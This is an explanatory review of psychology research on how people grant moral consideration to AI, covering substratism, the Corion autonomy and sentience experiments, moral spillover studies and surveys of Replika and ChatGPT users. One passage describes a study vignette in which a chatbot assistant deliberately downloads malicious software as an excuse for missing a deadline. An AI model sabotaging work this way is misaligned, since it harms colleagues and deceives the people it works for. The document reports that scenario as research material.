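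In the last two studies, the scale predicted how much people prioritized humans and animals over AIs, both in moral dilemmas and when donating to charity. It also predicted whether they chose to learn about an AI rights charity and its petition. These results partly answer the objection to the 2022 survey, because deciding where to send money is a different task from agreeing with another statement about AI.

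The physicist and science communicator Sabine Hossenfelder, whose summary O'Toole quotes, writes that participants favoured protecting one biological human over about 1,000 digital copies. This figure is second-hand and needs caution. She gives the same number for pigs, so 1,000 may have been the highest number on offer.

### Is it a bias?

Ladak and colleagues call substratism a bias, which seems to assume that people who value AI less are making a mistake. But two people might save a human before a digital copy of one for different reasons. One thinks the copy feels nothing, which is a belief about consciousness that might be wrong but isn't obviously a prejudice. The other accepts that the copy feels exactly what the human feels, but thinks its pain matters less because the copy runs on silicon. That attitude resembles racism or sexism. Both people could agree that artificial beings "always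 count for less than humans".

Ladak and colleagues address this partly by limiting their definition to devaluing an AI because of what it is made of. They also note that people show little moral concern even for AIs described as indistinguishable from humans. According to Hossenfelder's summary, the dilemmas also described the digital copies as having the same pleasures and capacity for pain as the originals. If participants accepted this, doubt about whether the copies had feelings could not explain their choices.

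Other experiments by Ladak suggest that many people don't accept it. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (Caviola, 2025) describes experiments that Caviola and Ladak ran about Emma, an imaginary colleague in the year 2200. Participants pictured an hour-long video call with her, then learned that she was an AI and that experts unanimously agreed she had real feelings. Even so, 70% attributed more sentience to an ant than to Emma. When the researchers presented her as a digital replica of a human, with all the brain capacities that make people sentient, her average rating rose only to about the ant's level.

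*Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* reports that, across experiments with 3,455 participants, many people gave the most advanced systems very low ratings while others gave very high ones, a split the averages don't show. Beliefs about whether a machine could ever feel may therefore explain much of the difference in moral concern, including some of what the substratism scale measures.

Doubt and prejudice can also be hard to separate in one person. People have denied that animals feel much when it suited them, as Pauketat pointed out in 2021, and they could do the same with machines. But sincere doubt can be reasonable, since researchers still disagree about what consciousness is and Caviola notes that theories of it are multiplying. Researchers could test for bias by asking participants how much they think the copy feels, then looking only at those who say it feels as much as the original.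 If these participants still put the human first, and those with higher substratism scores do so more often, the case for calling it bias would be much stronger.

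## What changes when people are told that an AI is autonomous or sentient?

In the AIMS survey, people who saw more mind in AI also saw more need for advocacy on its behalf, but this correlation cannot establish that one belief leads to the other. To test the link more directly, Pauketat and colleagues, including Daniel Shank of Missouri University of Science and Technology, randomly assigned 2,702 US adults to read different descriptions of the same imaginary AI and compared their reactions. The AI, called Corion, was a "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information. Each description presented Corion as autonomous, sentient, both or neither.

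Stories about AI usually combine autonomy and sentience, as with the android Data in *Star Trek*, so it is hard to tell which one people are reacting to. Real products may suggest one more than the other. A web agent that carries out tasks on its own seems autonomous, while a companion chatbot that expresses emotions seems sentient.

### How the researchers described Corion

The team began with three pilot studies. In the first, 124 people gave their own definitions of autonomy and sentience. They associated autonomy with independence, freedom, decision-making and control, and sentience with feeling, thinking, awareness and consciousness. Another 100 people ranked the capacities that belong to each concept, and they counted free will as part of both. A further 150 people tried out the descriptions.

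For Corion, autonomy meant having its own goals, acting independently and being able to switch itself on. Each description consisted of seven statements and an example about a cool breeze. The autonomous Corion turned itself on when the breeze cooled the room, gave up its calculations and decided to read about wind and heat. The non-autonomous Corion stayed off until someone turned it on for a new calculation. The sentient Corion felt "intense pleasure" at the breeze and remained content long afterwards, while the non-sentient one felt nothing.

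Everyone then read the same account of Corion's working day, in which the boss blames Corion for a mistake and makes it work overtime while its colleagues stop. Participants rated Corion's mental capacities from 0 to 100, including thinking analytically and having feelings. They also answered questions about robots and AIs in general on seven-point scales. The questions covered how people should treat AIs, whether fairness applies to them, how harmful they may be, and whether to ban developments such as sentient AI and AI-enhanced humans.

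### What held up across the experiments

Experiment 1 (254 participants) varied only autonomy, and Experiment 2 (256) only sentience. Experiment 3 (741) crossed the two, so that about a quarter of participants read each of the four combinations. Experiment 4 (1,451) repeated this design but dropped the labels "autonomy" and "sentience", in case they clashed with what people already understood by those words.

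The table gives the size of each effect as Cohen's d:

d = difference between the two groups' averages ÷ standard deviation of the answers

If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.25 means that the average person in one group scored higher than about 60% of the other group, and a d of 2 means higher than about 98%. The researchers reported the d values for Experiments 1 and 2, while those for Experiments 3 and 4 are approximate conversions from their F statistics, using d ≈ 2 × √(F ÷ residual degrees of freedom).

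| Outcome | Autonomy, Exp. 1 | Autonomy, Exp. 3 | Autonomy, Exp. 4 | Sentience, Exp. 2 | Sentience, Exp. 3 | Sentience, Exp. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind perceived in Corion | 1.47 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 2.14 | 2.49 | 1.97 |
| Support for treating AIs well | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.24* | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Belief that fairness applies to AIs | 0.33 | 0.14* | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Perceived harm from AI | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.32 | none | none |
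| Support for bans | none | none | none | 0.30 | −0.15 | none |

*An asterisk marks an effect that just missed statistical significance; "none" means no reliable effect.*

Both descriptions made people see much more mind in Corion. This is the largest effect in the table and the least surprising. People who have just read that Corion has moods and emotions may rate its capacity for feelings highly simply to go along with the story. Those who read about the sentient Corion rated its sentience at 69 out of 100 on average, yet people were much more sceptical about Emma, the imaginary AI colleague in Caviola and Ladak's experiments. The questions differed, but people may also find it easier to accept a premise than to believe it.

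People also inferred capacities that the descriptions did not mention. In Experiment 2, which varied only sentience, they rated the sentient Corion about 37 points higher on autonomy than the non-sentient one (d = 1.64). In Experiment 1, describing Corion as autonomous raised its perceived sentience by about 30 points (d = 1.30). When the later experiments specified both capacities, these effects shrank to d values of about 0.4 and 0.25. Pauketat and colleagues infer that people readily assume a sentient machine is also autonomous, and that the reverse assumption is weaker.

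The effects on moral consideration were small but always positive. In Experiment 1, for example, reading about an autonomous Corion raised support for treating AIs well by about 0.6 points on the seven-point scale. In Experiment 4, people gave AIs the least moral consideration when Corion was neither autonomous nor sentient. They gave more when Corion had either capacity, but not reliably more when it had both, although the researchers had expected the combination to have the largest effect.

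One reason for the small effects may be that the mind questions were about Corion, while the moral questions were about AIs in general. A reader could think that Corion deserves fair treatment without thinking that every robot does.

The team also pooled all 42 effects from the four experiments. The average d was 0.90 for sentience (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 1.22) and 0.70 for autonomy (0.38 to 1.01). They conclude from this that sentience influences reactions to AI more than autonomy does. But these averages combine very large effects on perceived mind with small ones on moral and political views, so neither describes a typical result. They also include the manipulation checks, which test whether participants took in the description. In Experiment 1, for instance, people rated the autonomous Corion's autonomy at 75 and the non-autonomous one's at 12.

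The results were consistent when the researchers left out perceived autonomy and perceived sentience, but that analysis still included mind perception. On the two moral measures alone, the table's figures for Experiments 3 and 4 average about 0.30 for sentience and 0.20 for autonomy. In Experiments 1 and 2, which varied each capacity separately, autonomy had the larger moral effects. The evidence that sentience changes moral views more than autonomy does is therefore fairly weak.

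### Why did sentience seem threatening only once?

Describing an AI as autonomous made it seem more harmful in every experiment that varied autonomy, although the effect was very small in the largest one. The description therefore increased both moral consideration and perceived harm, in line with the mixed findings on autonomous machines that Pauketat discussed in 2021.

Telling people that an AI was sentient had inconsistent effects. It increased perceived harm in Experiment 2 but not in the later experiments. It also increased support for bans in Experiment 2, but reduced it in Experiment 3 and had no effect in Experiment 4.

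Pauketat and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that Experiment 3 took place after the release of ChatGPT, when the news about AI had changed. The other is that people in Experiment 2 may have assumed that a sentient Corion was also autonomous, and found the autonomy threatening. Experiments 3 and 4 specified whether Corion was autonomous, which left less room for that assumption. Exploratory analyses of Experiment 4 gave the second explanation some support.

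This explanation fits the results on harm well, but it does not explain the results on bans, because autonomy did not increase support for bans in any experiment. The results on bans may be due to chance, since the two effects were modest (p = .016 and p = .037) and in opposite directions, and the largest experiment found no effect.

### How far do the results apply?

Participants were randomly assigned a description to read, so the groups can be fairly compared. The effects might be a different size in the whole population, though, because all the participants came from Prolific, whose users differ from the main AIMS sample in their attitudes to AI and may also react differently to new information about it.

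The descriptions were also extreme. The sentient Corion had "unlimited sensing capacities", and the non-autonomous one could never turn itself on. Real systems mostly fall in between, and seven statements aren't enough to establish what they feel. The researchers note that a sentient machine without autonomy is particularly hard to imagine, so some participants may not have been able to imagine one.

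The experiments measured attitudes shortly after people read a text. They did not test whether anyone would donate money, vote differently or treat a chatbot more kindly, or whether the effects lasted.

### Do people judge all AIs by the actions of one?

The Corion experiments changed opinions about AI in general by describing a single AI. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) studied how attitudes toward one AI carry over to AI in general, which they call moral spillover. Unlike the Corion experiments, their two preregistered experiments on Prolific were about an AI's actions rather than its nature.

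In Study 1, 720 people read about an assistant in an office with an important deadline. The assistant was a chatbot for roughly half the participants and a human for the rest. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloads malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, which disrupts the work of colleagues, many of whom are scolded. In the neutral version, the assistant follows standard procedure to download software and everyone carries on working. Participants then rated the assistant, and either chatbot assistants or human assistants in general, on how likely each was to act immorally and morally and how much moral consideration each deserved.

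Study 2 repeated the story with 684 new participants and an assistant called Ezal, a name that a pilot study had found to be neither very human nor very machine-like. This time, people rated both AIs in general and humans in general. The table gives average ratings, on a scale of 1 to 7, for the group the assistant belonged to.

| Group | Expected immorality after neutral act | Expected immorality after sabotage | Moral consideration after neutral act | Moral consideration after sabotage |
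|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (Study 1) | 2.74 | 3.93 | 3.82 | 3.45 |
| Human assistants (Study 1) | 2.67 | 3.49 | 5.89 | 5.53 |
| AIs in general (Study 2) | 2.51 | 3.61 | 4.28 | 3.65 |
| Humans in general (Study 2) | 4.05 | 4.15 | 6.59 | 6.34 |

In Study 1, the sabotage damaged the reputation of chatbot assistants and human assistants about equally. In Study 2, it made people think worse of AIs in general, but its effects on their view of humans in general were not statistically significant. This difference is the "double standard" of the title.

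The phrase is a little misleading because it describes how much opinions changed, not which group people viewed more negatively. Even after reading about the AI's sabotage, people expected less immorality from AIs (3.61) than from humans (4.15). They also judged Ezal less harshly when it was an AI. But they gave AIs far less moral consideration than humans, whatever the assistant had done.

Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as an outgroup, and that members of an outgroup tend to look alike from outside. This explanation draws on the same group psychology as Pauketat's early work, but the experiments did not measure how alike people thought AIs were. The result could also come from differences in experience. Most adults know much more about humans, good and bad, than about AIs, so one dishonest human assistant would change their view of the group less than one dishonest AI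 would. Some generalisation may be sensible, since many chatbots are copies of the same model and may share its faults.

Study 2 also gave the assistant a name, widened the group from assistants to all humans or all AIs, and had everyone rate both groups. Any of these changes could have stopped the spillover to humans.

The researchers excluded 182 of the 866 people they recruited for Study 2, many because they failed to identify whether Ezal was a human or an AI. This left 322 people in the human conditions and 362 in the AI conditions. Excluding people after random assignment can make the groups less comparable, particularly if one version of the story confuses more people than the other.

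### People with real chatbots

Corion and Ezal are fictional, but some people spend hours every week with real chatbots. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Companionship*, surveyed 101 regular users of ChatGPT and 101 of Replika, which its maker markets as a companion, and interviewed 15 from each group. Among Replika users, 28% thought that sentient AI already existed, compared with 9% of ChatGPT users. People who supported rights for their own chatbot also tended to support rights for AI in general (correlations of .72 for Replika and .78 for ChatGPT). This could be spillover from attitudes towards one chatbot to attitudes towards all AI, but people also choose their chatbots, and Replika users were more inclined towards techno-animism. The researchers adjusted for this and similar attitudes, which helps, but it cannot show that the relationships changed anyone's views.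 In the interviews, they found what they call "bounded personhood", in which users become deeply attached to a chatbot but hesitate to say that it has real human qualities. One man described himself as married to his Replika, yet he was "not ready" to believe that it truly had thoughts and emotions.
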